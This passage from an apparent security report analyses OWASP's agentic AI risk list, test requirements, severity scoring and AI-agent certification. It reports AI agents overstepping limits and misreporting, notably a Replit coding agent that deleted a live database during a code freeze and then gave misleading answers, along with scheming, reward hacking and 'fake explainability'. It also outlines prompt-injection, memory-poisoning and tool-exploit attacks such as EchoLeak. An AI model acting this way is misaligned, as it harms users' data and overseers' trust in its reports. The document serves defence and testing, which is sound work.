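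A review board of eleven people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft's AI red team and several companies, including the agent-security vendor Zenity, also advised the project. The board had expertise but wasn't an outside check on the project, and five members also supplied endorsements for the press release.

The procedure for the agent list differs most from that for the LLM list in how it uses incidents. For the 2026 LLM ranking, OWASP counted thousands of records and gave the count a quarter of the weight. OWASP's launch material for the agent list describes no such count and no formula for the order. Instead, the contributors used incidents to decide what the entries should cover and to illustrate them. This was sensible in 2025, when agents were new and there were few incidents to count, but an illustration shows only that something can happen. Which illustrations are chosen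 also depends on who brings them forward. In OODA Loop's *The Real-World Attacks Behind OWASP Agentic AI Top 10*, a security vendor announces that the list cites two of the vendor's own discoveries.

The difference between, say, fourth place and eighth therefore means little. Sotiropoulos himself singles out ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09 for an assistant that its vendor supplies and contains, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, but ASI03, ASI04, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10 for networks of agents that belong to different organisations.

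### What the ten entries cover

Two later works explain what falls under each entry. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* restates the risks and adds controls for them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses the entries to label public incidents and states the minimum evidence required for each label. The third column below mainly follows the Registry's wording. The last column lists the incidents that Sotiropoulos and his co-authors named at launch.

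| Entry | What fails | Does it need an outside attacker? | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text that the agent reads changes its objective | Yes | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | No, an ambiguous request can be enough | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights meant for someone else | Usually, though credentials can leak by accident | None |
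| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or other component is hostile or altered | Yes | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs where none should | Usually | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in the agent's memory steers later tasks | Usually, though an agent can also store its own errors | Gemini memory attack |
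| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages | Yes | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | No | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on false output and takes a harmful action | No | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose or authorised scope | Unclear from the definition | Replit |

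EchoLeak closely resembles the attack on the sales assistant. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. The user only had to ask Copilot for something that led it to retrieve the email. In the AutoGPT case, according to Sotiropoulos, an early agent visited a web page with instructions to download and run a script. The agent did so, and the attacker's commands then escaped from the container (a sealed-off environment for running software) to the host computer. In the Gemini attack, crafted text entered the long-term memory of Google's assistant, which was still giving wrong answers weeks later.

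The GitHub exploit involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools. The tool returned text that looked like guidance on what to do next, and the agent followed it using its own valid credentials. Sotiropoulos illustrates identity abuse with a scenario rather than a named case. A coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a lesser agent during a handover, and an attacker then asks that agent to make a private code repository public. In his scenario for insecure communication, an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description so that other agents send it their instructions.

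Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries on the list "are not theoretical risks". The attacks do work on real products, but an attack can work without harming a customer. For example, Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated because they found no record that any customer lost data.

### Cascading Failures

*Cascading Failures*, a training lesson from the security company Snyk, explains that the entry concerns how a fault spreads, whatever its cause, and that the first fault may be a hallucination, a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted reply from a tool.

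Suppose the sales assistant misreads a price per box as a price per item and enters it in the customer database. A second agent sends quotes to forty customers at that price, and a third orders stock to meet the resulting demand. Nobody attacked the company, and the second and third agents worked correctly with the wrong price, so a tester who examined each agent separately might find nothing wrong with those two.

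In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other defensive agents accept the alert and shut systems down, so the company's own defenses cause an outage. The outage would be the same whether the false alert came from an intruder or from the model's own mistake.

SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, produced in partnership with OWASP, lists signs of a cascade: rapid spread, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat an unsafe action. The controls in LatticeFlow AI's version include quotas and circuit breakers, which stop a process when it crosses a set limit. For instance, ordinary code could halt all quotes if a price falls by more than a fifth. This limit works whether a thief or a misreading changed the price, which is a good reason to define the entry by how the fault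 spreads.

The entry is weakly supported, since the launch post names no incident for it and the false-alert case is hypothetical. But connected agents were rare in 2025, so the lack of cases then is weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Human-Agent Trust Exploitation

Summaries of ASI09 differ on who exploits the user's trust. Sotiropoulos writes of attackers who exploit users' excessive trust. In his example, a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that it has checked a supplier's payment against company policy, and a finance employee approves a fraudulent transfer. Snyk's *Human-agent trust exploitation* also includes cases where someone abuses trust unintentionally or where the agent itself abuses it. Kumar and colleagues require the least, only that the agent's output is incorrect and that a person relies on it too much and takes the consequential action.

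On the broad reading, ASI09 covers much of what the LLM list calls Misinformation, but unlike Misinformation, it requires a person to take the final step. The registry separately counts 36 cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them involved real harm. The proportion is probably this high because few people report a wrong answer that they caught in time.

ASI09 matters most for its effect on other safeguards, such as the approval step for the sales assistant's outgoing mail. If the assistant has been right 300 times, the salesperson may stop reading before clicking "approve", and the step then no longer protects against bad messages. LatticeFlow AI uses the same check, for human approval of high-risk actions, under five of the ten entries (ASI01, ASI02, ASI05, ASI08 and ASI09). The check tests whether the product's design includes approval steps, but it can't show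 whether the people approving actions pay attention.

A misleading explanation makes their job harder. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* describes "fake explainability", in which an agent gives a plausible reason that hides what it is doing. LatticeFlow AI's controls therefore call for a plain summary of the risk that doesn't come from the model's own reasoning. The salesperson would see a warning generated by ordinary code, "This sends 20 internal messages to an address you have never written to", instead of the assistant's explanation of why the customer needs them.

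### Rogue Agents

OWASP's definition of rogue agents, which Snyk's *Rogue agents* reproduces, begins with "malicious or compromised AI agents" that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope. Read literally, this excludes an agent that is neither malicious nor compromised but pursues the wrong aim, such as the sales assistant that, with no hostile email involved, marks awkward enquiries as resolved.

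The list was plainly meant to include such cases. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce the entry with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and one of Sotiropoulos's slides describes an agent that becomes "misaligned or compromised", although another uses only "compromised or malicious". LatticeFlow AI includes goal drift and reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the job it stands for. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* adds scheming, where an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective. Aikido's summary gives the example of a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups.

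ASI10 therefore includes misalignment in its explanations and examples, but the opening words of its definition mention only malice and compromise. A company that copies only those words into a policy or contract could leave out misalignment without noticing.

The incident OWASP chose involved no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Sotiropoulos writes that the agent had invented a maintenance task and later gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

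The case is a clear example of harm without an attacker, but a weaker example of a hidden aim. The agent may simply have produced false statements about its work, as language models often do. Sotiropoulos seems to lean towards this explanation, since he heads a slide on deceptive behaviour "not a Terminator Movie" and points to OpenAI research on why models make things up. The agent was also able to delete the database because it had permission to, and ASI02 or Excessive Agency would describe that part just as well.

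Incident records support ASI10 and its neighbouring entries better than a single anecdote can. Kumar and colleagues collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 336 of them, the system was generative AI and the agent itself acted. Someone suffered real harm in 81 of those cases, and 34 of the 81 (42 per cent) had no adversary. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from such failures, because failures without an attacker tend to become public when they do damage, while researchers publish many attacks that hurt nobody. The team's employer also sells agent-security products. Still, 34 harmful cases are enough to show that a list limited to attacks would miss a substantial kind of failure. Whether more capable agents will pursue hidden aims is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments.

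Rogue agents are hard to catch because each of their actions may be permitted. Snyk illustrates this with a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's search index. Indexer reads an internal memo that recommends favouring popular documents, and from then on it ranks security warnings low because few people open them. It deletes nothing and breaks no rules, but staff can no longer find the warnings.

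Snyk's main remedy is a machine-readable statement of the inputs, tools and outputs an agent should use. Software enforces these limits even when the agent's permissions would allow more. Snyk admits that this is not yet a mature standard. It would also miss the wrongly closed enquiries, because closing enquiries is part of the sales assistant's job. Snyk's other suggestion, auditing samples of what an agent has ranked low, would be easier to adapt to this case. The company could pick twenty "resolved" enquiries a week and ask the customers whether anyone had answered them.

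### Least agency and the case against it

The agent list's general advice is a principle OWASP calls least agency. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), this means a company should give an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The older rule of least privilege limits what a program can reach, and least agency also limits how much it can decide and do before a person or a fixed rule intervenes. Under least privilege, the sales assistant could open only its own salesperson's customer records. Least agency might further restrict it to drafting replies without sending them and proposing to close an enquiry without closing it. These limits reduce the damage that a stranger's email or the assistant's own mistakes can do.

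Larry Maccherone objected to Excessive Agency in the 2026 LLM list on the grounds that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults. His objection applies equally to least agency. He told ReversingLabs that the cure for excessive agency is "more agency — pointed at the right thing". Engineers can review ordinary software before release because its behaviour is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour anew each time it runs, so nobody can approve all of it in advance. Maccherone accepts the aim of containing damage, but he fears that companies will respond by adding more and more approval steps. He would rather they built systems that detect a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt.

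He is right about approval steps, and ASI09 is a reason to distrust them. But a company can set an agent's limits in advance even if it can't predict the agent's behaviour. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and access software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic. For example, an agent can't use a credential for one customer record to open another.

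Fast feedback also helps less when harm is quick or permanent. Snyk cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update left old code running on one server. An agent with broad authority to make repairs can itself start a cascade, as the defensive agents do in Sotiropoulos's false-alert example.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a particular task than in general. A repair agent could have wide permission to read logs and test fixes on a copy of the system, but only narrow permission to change the live system, with an automatic way to undo each change. It would have the agency Maccherone wants for diagnosis, and its mistakes would do much less harm. The remaining disagreement is about urgent repairs that can't wait for a test, where a company has to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a wrong fix.

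### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), which follows the approach of its ATT&CK catalogue. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or extracting data, and doesn't rank them or limit them to ten. Its case studies describe incidents and research exercises as sequences of these techniques.

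An ATLAS description of the attack on the sales assistant would list the stranger's steps in order: finding an address that the assistant reads, planting the hidden instruction, getting the assistant to call its mail tool, and collecting the messages. This suits a tester planning a realistic attack, or an investigator who wants to know at which step the company could have noticed it. It is less useful to a developer who has two weeks and doesn't know which problem to fix first.

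A ranked list suits that developer better. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with turning scattered research into "accessible, testable categories". It also finds that they lack detail on how attacks unfold and are hard to translate into specific controls. ATLAS provides the missing detail on how attacks unfold.

A catalogue of attack techniques such as ATLAS has little room for failures that involve no attacker. Before the agent list came out, Trend Micro observed that accidental harm from AI often stems from a weakness that matches neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. ASI08, ASI09 and ASI10 now give OWASP's readers categories for many of these cases. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one OWASP code to each of the 451 records within the agent list's scope, but left links to ATLAS optional. Because 350 of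 those records needed more than one code, the entries work better as search labels than as separate categories for counting.

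## Turning a list of risks into requirements and test cases

To act on a risk list, a company has to turn the entries into things somebody can check. Companies have tried this with OWASP's Top 10 for web applications since 2003, and their experience shows where the process tends to fail.

### The web Top 10 as a testing standard

Organisations use the web list as a de facto standard, although OWASP's guidance for the 2021 edition calls it the "bare minimum" for code review and penetration testing. Its entries are risks, and testers can't turn every risk into a test. Insecure Design, for example, is beyond the scope of most testing. Logging is nearly as hard to test, because penetration testers often work on a copy of the system that is monitored less closely than the live one. To learn whether the company would notice a real attack, someone has to interview staff and review how they handled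 past incidents. OWASP therefore discourages any claim of full coverage of the Top 10, "because it's simply untrue".

*OWASP Top 10 2025*, a January 2026 review by Dominik Holzapfel of the security firm NVISO, covers each category in OWASP's latest list of web application risks. Holzapfel assumes an outside tester who can use the application but probably can't see its source code or administer its servers. Three of the ten categories are central to such a test: Broken Access Control, Injection and Authentication Failures. Even for access control, the tester needs documents or interviews to learn who should see which data.

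A tester can partly check five more categories. They can see that a site encrypts its traffic badly, but not how the company stores the data afterwards. They can easily spot an outdated software library, but not a careless release process. The last two categories, Insecure Design and Logging and Alerting Failures, are outside the usual scope of testing.

Holzapfel also finds that the list has become harder to test against over time. OWASP has added twelve categories and removed only seven, so it has had to merge specific flaws into broad headings. He considers it equally unwise to request or sell a penetration test "according to the Top 10". NVISO bases its own tests on the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a longer OWASP catalogue of checkable requirements, as OWASP recommends.

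Excessive Agency, third on the 2026 list for LLM applications, is much like Insecure Design because both come from choices people make before anyone writes code. If AI products follow the web precedent, outside testers will be much better at finding injection flaws than at judging whether an agent should have been given its powers.

### Requirements for AI systems

OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is the AI counterpart to its ASVS. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, which cover topics from training data to monitoring and include one on agents. According to OWASP, the two Top 10 lists raise awareness of risks, and the AISVS supplies the detailed controls.

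Each requirement has a level. Level 1 is for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The sales assistant edits customer records, so its owner should aim for Level 2.

Requirement C9.4.3, from the agent chapter of version 1.0, reads: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." The credentials are the keys or tokens that the assistant uses to log in to other systems. A tester would ask for the schedule, compare it with the dates on the current keys, and try to log in with a key that should have expired. These checks don't involve the language model. The requirement is easy to meet because it sets no maximum time between key changes, so a company that scheduled them every ten years would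 pass.

OWASP's *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, an April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, contains requirements closer to the assistant's main dangers. Under draft requirement 9.2.1, the software that runs the agent must have a gate that "blocks privileged or irreversible actions", such as deletions and external notifications, "until an explicit human approval is received and verified". A tester would ask the assistant to write to an outside address and confirm that the message waits, then send a request straight to the mail tool with no approval attached. (The numbering has changed since this draft, in which C9.4.3 was about audit logs, and OWASP now asks people to cite the version along with the number.)

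OWASP's earlier version of 9.2.1 stated only that such actions "require explicit human-in-loop approval". A company might have claimed to meet that with a written policy or an instruction telling the model to ask first. The revised wording specifies where the approval check has to be, so a tester can try to bypass it.

Under draft requirement 9.6.4, ordinary code must make all access decisions, "never" the AI model. To check this, a tester could log in as one salesperson, try to persuade the assistant that this person is allowed to see a colleague's customers, and ask for one of their records. If the assistant refuses, an outside tester can't tell whether the code blocked the request or the model declined it. A model that declined might agree next time, so the tester also has to read the code or call the database tool without going through the model.

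Requirement 9.7.2 of the draft, "post-execution checks confirm the intended outcome was achieved", could also apply to misalignment. Such a check could catch the assistant marking awkward enquiries as resolved, but only if someone defines the intended outcome as the customer getting an answer. A check that only looks for the status "resolved" will confirm the assistant's mistake. A tester can verify that a check exists and runs, but needs to understand the business to know whether it checks the right thing.

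In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a post for the assurance company LRQA, Mark Beard reports that the final agent chapter still covers human approval, runtime authorisation, tool isolation and kill switches. He recommends using the standard in penetration tests, audits and purchasing. LRQA sells this kind of work, but Beard is right in his main argument that a board can approve an AI policy without anyone having checked that the controls work.

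*The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post about an earlier draft of the AISVS, objects that most teams rent a model through an online interface and control perhaps 10 per cent of what the standard covers. They can't inspect the training data, for instance. The objection is fair for the chapters on training data and the model's supply chain. But 10 per cent looks too low for a company that builds an agent, because the chapters on access control, agents, tool connections and monitoring largely cover software around the model. The post also recommends starting with input validation to defend against prompt injection. For the sales assistant, the agent chapter is probably a better place to start, since a gate on outgoing mail is more dependable than a filter on incoming text.

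### Test guides and scanners

Testers need a procedure for checking whether a system meets its requirements, and OWASP's AI Testing Guide is meant to provide one. HackerNoob Tips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* describes it as a practical, repeatable method for testing reliability and responsible deployment as well as security. OWASP classifies the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work, so "tested to the OWASP guide" doesn't yet mean that a product has met a mature standard.

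The OWASP AI Exchange guide describes how to test for prompt injection. The tester collects known attacks, adapts them to the product and pairs each one with a way of detecting success, such as searching the output for a particular customer's phone number. The tester sends the attacks through the same filters as real traffic and delivers hidden instructions by the route an outsider would use. The tester also rewords the attacks to get past filters and runs each one several times.

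Deciding whether the product passed takes judgement. Under the AI Exchange rule, the product fails if the company can't accept the severity of the harm, given how likely someone is to attempt the attack. Two companies could therefore get identical results and reach opposite verdicts. Testers following the procedure also exclude, before they begin, any attack whose consequences the company would accept. This saves effort, but a reader of the final score won't know which attacks were excluded unless the report lists them. Under the guide, testers of agents should report untested threat categories as findings in their own right.

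Open-source scanners automate part of this work by sending a library of attacks to a model or product and scoring the replies. Several label their tests with OWASP entry numbers. In garak, a scanner from Nvidia, a test for prompt injection may carry the tag "owasp:llm01". Commercial tools do similar work; LatticeFlow AI, for example, divides the ten agent risks into 41 controls and links them to specific evaluations.

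OWASP labels let a company sort hundreds of test results under ten familiar headings, but they don't show how thorough the tests are. A scanner can report results under Excessive Agency whether it runs one test or fifty. Each label also needs an edition year, because OWASP renumbers its entries between editions.

### Excessive Agency, from entry to verdict

Suppose the security team wants to know whether the sales assistant has excessive agency. OWASP defines the risk relative to the task, so someone has to specify the task. The head of sales wants routine enquiries answered within the hour, which means the assistant must be able to send mail. If drafts had been enough, the team could have avoided most of the danger by removing the mail tool. Agreeing on the task with the head of sales probably affects the company's exposure more than any later test, but it won't appear in the test results.

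The team then adopts the approval rule from the first section as its requirement, so the assistant sends nothing to an outside address without a person's approval. This requirement is narrower than the entry, which covered every power the assistant has. *Human in the loop*, a requirement from the commercial testing firm Fluid Attacks, is broader and calls for approval of writing, deleting or sending information. But on a morning with six replies and four record updates, it would require ten approvals instead of six, and people tend to read each action less carefully when they have more to approve.

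Next, the tester turns the requirement into test cases. The results below are invented. In the first run, the approval rule exists only as an instruction to the model. The developers then move the rule into the mail tool's code.

| Test | First run | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an ordinary reply to a customer, then approve it | The message waits, then goes out | The same |
| Call the mail tool directly, without approval | The message goes out | The tool refuses |
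| Plant 40 emails with hidden instructions and run each five times | 3 of 200 attempts send mail | 3 of 200 attempts reach the tool, which holds all three |
| Verdict on the requirement | Not met | Met |

The model follows strangers' instructions just as often after the fix, but the product passes because the requirement was about what leaves the company. This is a good result, and it shows why the AI Exchange recommends testing tool calls separately from the model. The second test found the flaw in one attempt, whereas 40 hostile emails could easily have produced no failures by chance.

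A company that relied on a scanner alone might have only the third test. It would test whether prompts can make the assistant write to strangers without deciding whether the assistant should be able to do so at all. An assistant whose model resists all 200 attempts still has permission to write to strangers, and the next model its supplier installs may be easier to fool. An assistant with no mail tool would be much safer, but it would also score 0 of 200, so the prompt test can't distinguish between the two.

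A review of permissions does distinguish them. The reviewer lists each tool and permission, writes down which part of the task needs it, and removes any that the task doesn't need. For the sales assistant, this might take an afternoon. The reviewer has to understand the job, which may be why the review is harder to sell as an automated product. Fluid Attacks verifies its human-approval requirement only in the plan that includes its hacking team, not in its cheaper automated plan.

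The verdict "met" also doesn't show that the salesperson reads each message before approving it. The approval window may not show the full list of recipients, which the draft AISVS requires only from Level 2. A stranger's email could still make the assistant change a customer's delivery address. A manager who sees only "Excessive Agency: pass" would have no reason to suspect these problems.

### Scoring the severity of a flaw

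When a test finds a flaw, the company has to decide how urgent it is. Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS score and raises it according to how much freedom the AI agent has. OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), along with a mapping to AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents. In July 2026, Spektion, a security vendor, still described AIVSS as early-stage.

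The formula in version 0.8 is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

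Take the flaw from the first run, in which a hidden instruction makes the assistant send mail, and suppose the testers give it a CVSS score of 7.0. The OWASP rubric might give these factor scores:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Acts in the live system without a person's sign-off |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can read and write, but only mail and customer records |
| Language | 1 | Ordinary language drives its tool calls |
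| Context | 0.5 | Draws on a narrow range of information |
| Non-determinism | 1 | Behaviour varies, with weak guards |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not its reasons |
| Persistence | 0.5 | Remembers only the current session |
| Identity | 0 | Always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its own settings or code |

The factors add up to 5. With a working exploit, the uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.455. With weak safeguards, the final score is 8.455, which rounds to 8.5. That puts the flaw in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

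Assessors will disagree about some of the factors, but raising Tools, Context and Opacity to 1 would only bring the score to 8.9, which is still High. The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. If an assessor called the existing safeguards strong, the score would fall to 5.7, or Medium. No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, even one that attackers are already using to take over whole systems. The mitigation factor can push the result below the CVSS score, as it does here, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor.

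OWASP says it stops at 0.67 because no safeguard can fully remove the risk that comes from an agent's freedom. It also says the number is provisional: the designers chose it by consensus and plan to adjust it as companies report results. Until then, a reader who sees a Medium score should ask who judged the safeguards strong, and on what evidence.

The document's ten worked examples all assume weak safeguards. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven end up rated Critical and three High. A scale that puts every example in its top two bands gives a team little help in choosing what to fix first. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so teams shouldn't average them or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. The same caution should apply to the inputs, because the formula adds ten ordinal ratings together, giving an agent's long-term memory the same weight as its ability to rewrite its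 own code.

Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation has the lowest of the ten scores, 7.1, although the closest entry on OWASP's agent list, Agent Goal Hijack, ranks first. Much of the difference comes from the scenario that was scored, in which an attacker slowly steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. Under the same heading, the document also describes an email that makes an agent send out confidential information and then delete the evidence. That scenario would start from a higher CVSS score. An AIVSS score therefore applies to one scenario in one product, not to a whole category of risk.

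The best part of the AIVSS is its advice on reading the factors. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP tells companies to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of only patching the flaw. This addresses the design question that the prompt test left out. Unfortunately, following the advice lowers the score only slightly. If a person had to approve everything the sales assistant did, Autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, but with the same CVSS score the AIVSS score would only drop from 8.5 to 8.2.

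### The case for simple requirements

Despite these losses, one good reason to reduce risks to short requirements is that people who build, buy and test software need to be able to talk to each other. OWASP's *口絵*, the opening page of a March 2026 draft of the AISVS, aims to give developers, testers, vendors, regulators and consumers "a common language". A supplier can easily give a reassuring answer to "Is the assistant safe?", but "Does the runtime block outside mail until a person approves it?" is much harder to evade, and a buyer can put it in a contract. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a related effort called MOSAIC, in which the OWASP AI Exchange has linked the terms and controls of several AI security standards so that people can translate between them.

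Fixed checks are also easier to repeat after every update than an expert's general impression of the product, however insightful. When the supplier replaces the assistant's model, the company can rerun the same three tests that afternoon and compare the results.

Small teams benefit most, because a company with five engineers can't commission a deep audit and may not employ anyone who has thought about agents forging approvals. In the April draft, 12 of the agent chapter's 45 requirements were at Level 1, including the approval gate and limits on an agent's spending and running time. Five engineers could plausibly work through those 12. Without such a list, the team in the example might never have learned that its approval rule was only a sentence in the model's instructions.

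Teams may treat the minimum as the target, as many users of the web Top 10 did. Whether they do depends largely on when they first use the requirements. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) argues for using them during design, before any penetration test, and Holzapfel likewise wants security people involved long before an application goes live. At that stage, the approval requirement naturally leads the team to ask whether the assistant needs to send mail at all, and dropping the feature takes almost no work. Two weeks before launch, with the head of sales expecting replies within the hour, the team is more likely to add the gate, run the tests and record a pass.

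## Certificates, insurers and private buyers

Suppose a bank wants to buy the sales assistant from a software vendor instead of building its own. The bank can watch a demonstration, but it can't see the code that holds outgoing mail or the permissions on the customer database. It may not be allowed to attack the product either, since the vendor probably runs it on servers shared with other customers. The demonstration could look the same whether the vendor has a working approval gate or only a sentence in the model's instructions.

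The bank therefore asks for evidence. A questionnaire costs the least. The bank asks whether the assistant can send mail without a person's approval, the vendor writes "no", and usually nobody checks, although a false answer may give the bank a legal claim later. A test report from an outside firm contains much more information, but vendors are reluctant to share lists of their own flaws, and the bank needs someone who can judge the quality of the testing. A certificate saves a lot of repeated work because a third party examines the product once and hundreds of buyers can rely on the result, but a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't see the evidence behind it.

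A certificate helps the bank only if it is harder for bad vendors to get than for good ones. If a vendor with no approval gate can pass with the same fee and effort as a vendor that has one, the bank learns only that the vendor paid the fee. The certificate's value depends on what the examiners check and whether they lose anything by being lenient.

### How OWASP's entries reach buyers

FINOS, a foundation through which banks and technology companies share open-source software, publishes an AI governance framework for the financial industry. It has a reference page for OWASP's agent list, with links for entries such as Agent Goal Hijack and Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. A bank's risk officer can easily turn these entries into questions for a vendor, such as "What stops the text of an incoming email from changing the assistant's objective?"

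The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* directs auditors to ask whether a model's risk profile determines how often and how deeply the provider audits it, and whether controls exist for data handling, model access and the integrity of updates. It also directs them to examine applicable existing certificates and reports. One auditor's conclusion can therefore rest partly on another's, and a mistake in the earlier report can carry over into the later one if nobody retests the product.

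OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. A bank that requires its suppliers to follow NIST's controls can use the crosswalk to see which of those controls relate to prompt injection.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

The bank will probably first receive a SOC 2 report, which is an accounting firm's report on a vendor's general controls. A "Type 2" report covers how those controls worked over several months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for individual AI agents, from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

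| | What examiners look at | Who oversees the examiners | Do they attack the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The vendor's general controls over its service | AICPA, the professional body for US accountants | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | Outside accreditation authorities | No |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent product | AIUC | Yes, at least every three months |

For the sales assistant, a SOC 2 auditor might check that the vendor closes the accounts of staff who leave. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask who is responsible for AI risks and how the vendor assesses them. Neither would have to test the assistant with a hostile email, so a vendor could hold a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell an assistant that forwards the mailbox to a stranger. Sensiba, an audit firm that works with all three schemes, similarly argues that ISO/IEC 42001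 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

However, ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger outside supervision than AIUC's certification, since AIUC accredits its own auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* explains that recognised accreditation authorities oversee the certifying bodies. BSI, the British standards organisation, has also released an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that carry out these audits.

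Vendors can combine the schemes. Fieldguide, which makes software for audit and advisory firms, already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it announced AIUC-1 certification for its agents in May 2026 (Fieldguide, 2026).

### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says that experts from the AI developer Anthropic founded AIUC and developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE. AIUC included the standard's full text in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard's 15 July release has 51 active requirements: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm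 to society. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have and often others that it "may" have.

The vendor first decides which product to certify. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) advises companies with several agents to start with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. But the vendor can start with a safer one. If it sells one version of the sales assistant that only drafts replies and another that sends them, the bank learns little about the sending version from a certificate for the drafting version.

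AIUC's staff then look for places where the vendor's safeguards fall short of the standard, and help the vendor fix them. Much of the benefit of certification may come at this stage, because each fix makes customers safer even if nobody looks at the certificate.

AIUC next attacks the product to test for prompt injection, data leaks, made-up answers, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools. Sensiba says each agent faces "thousands of adversarial prompts" before AIUC issues a certificate, but a buyer can learn little from that number without knowing how varied the prompts were and who judged the results. The vendor then fixes the flaws AIUC finds. If AIUC retests with only the same attacks, a pass may show only that the vendor blocked those attacks, so a buyer should ask whether the retest included new ones.

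An outside auditor reviews policies, production code, configuration and logs. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the auditor then sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sensiba names six firms in the auditor network: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba itself. BSI also offers the audit of policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

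Some of these auditors still have only provisional accreditation. Coalfire (2026) announced its provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba explains that its own provisional status means a "witness audit" is under way, in which the accrediting body watches the auditor do a real job. An early client's audit may therefore also be used to assess the auditor.

The whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. The certificate is valid for twelve months, provided the product undergoes technical tests at least every three months. Fin advises buyers to ask for the full report, because it specifies the product, the version of the standard and the test results.

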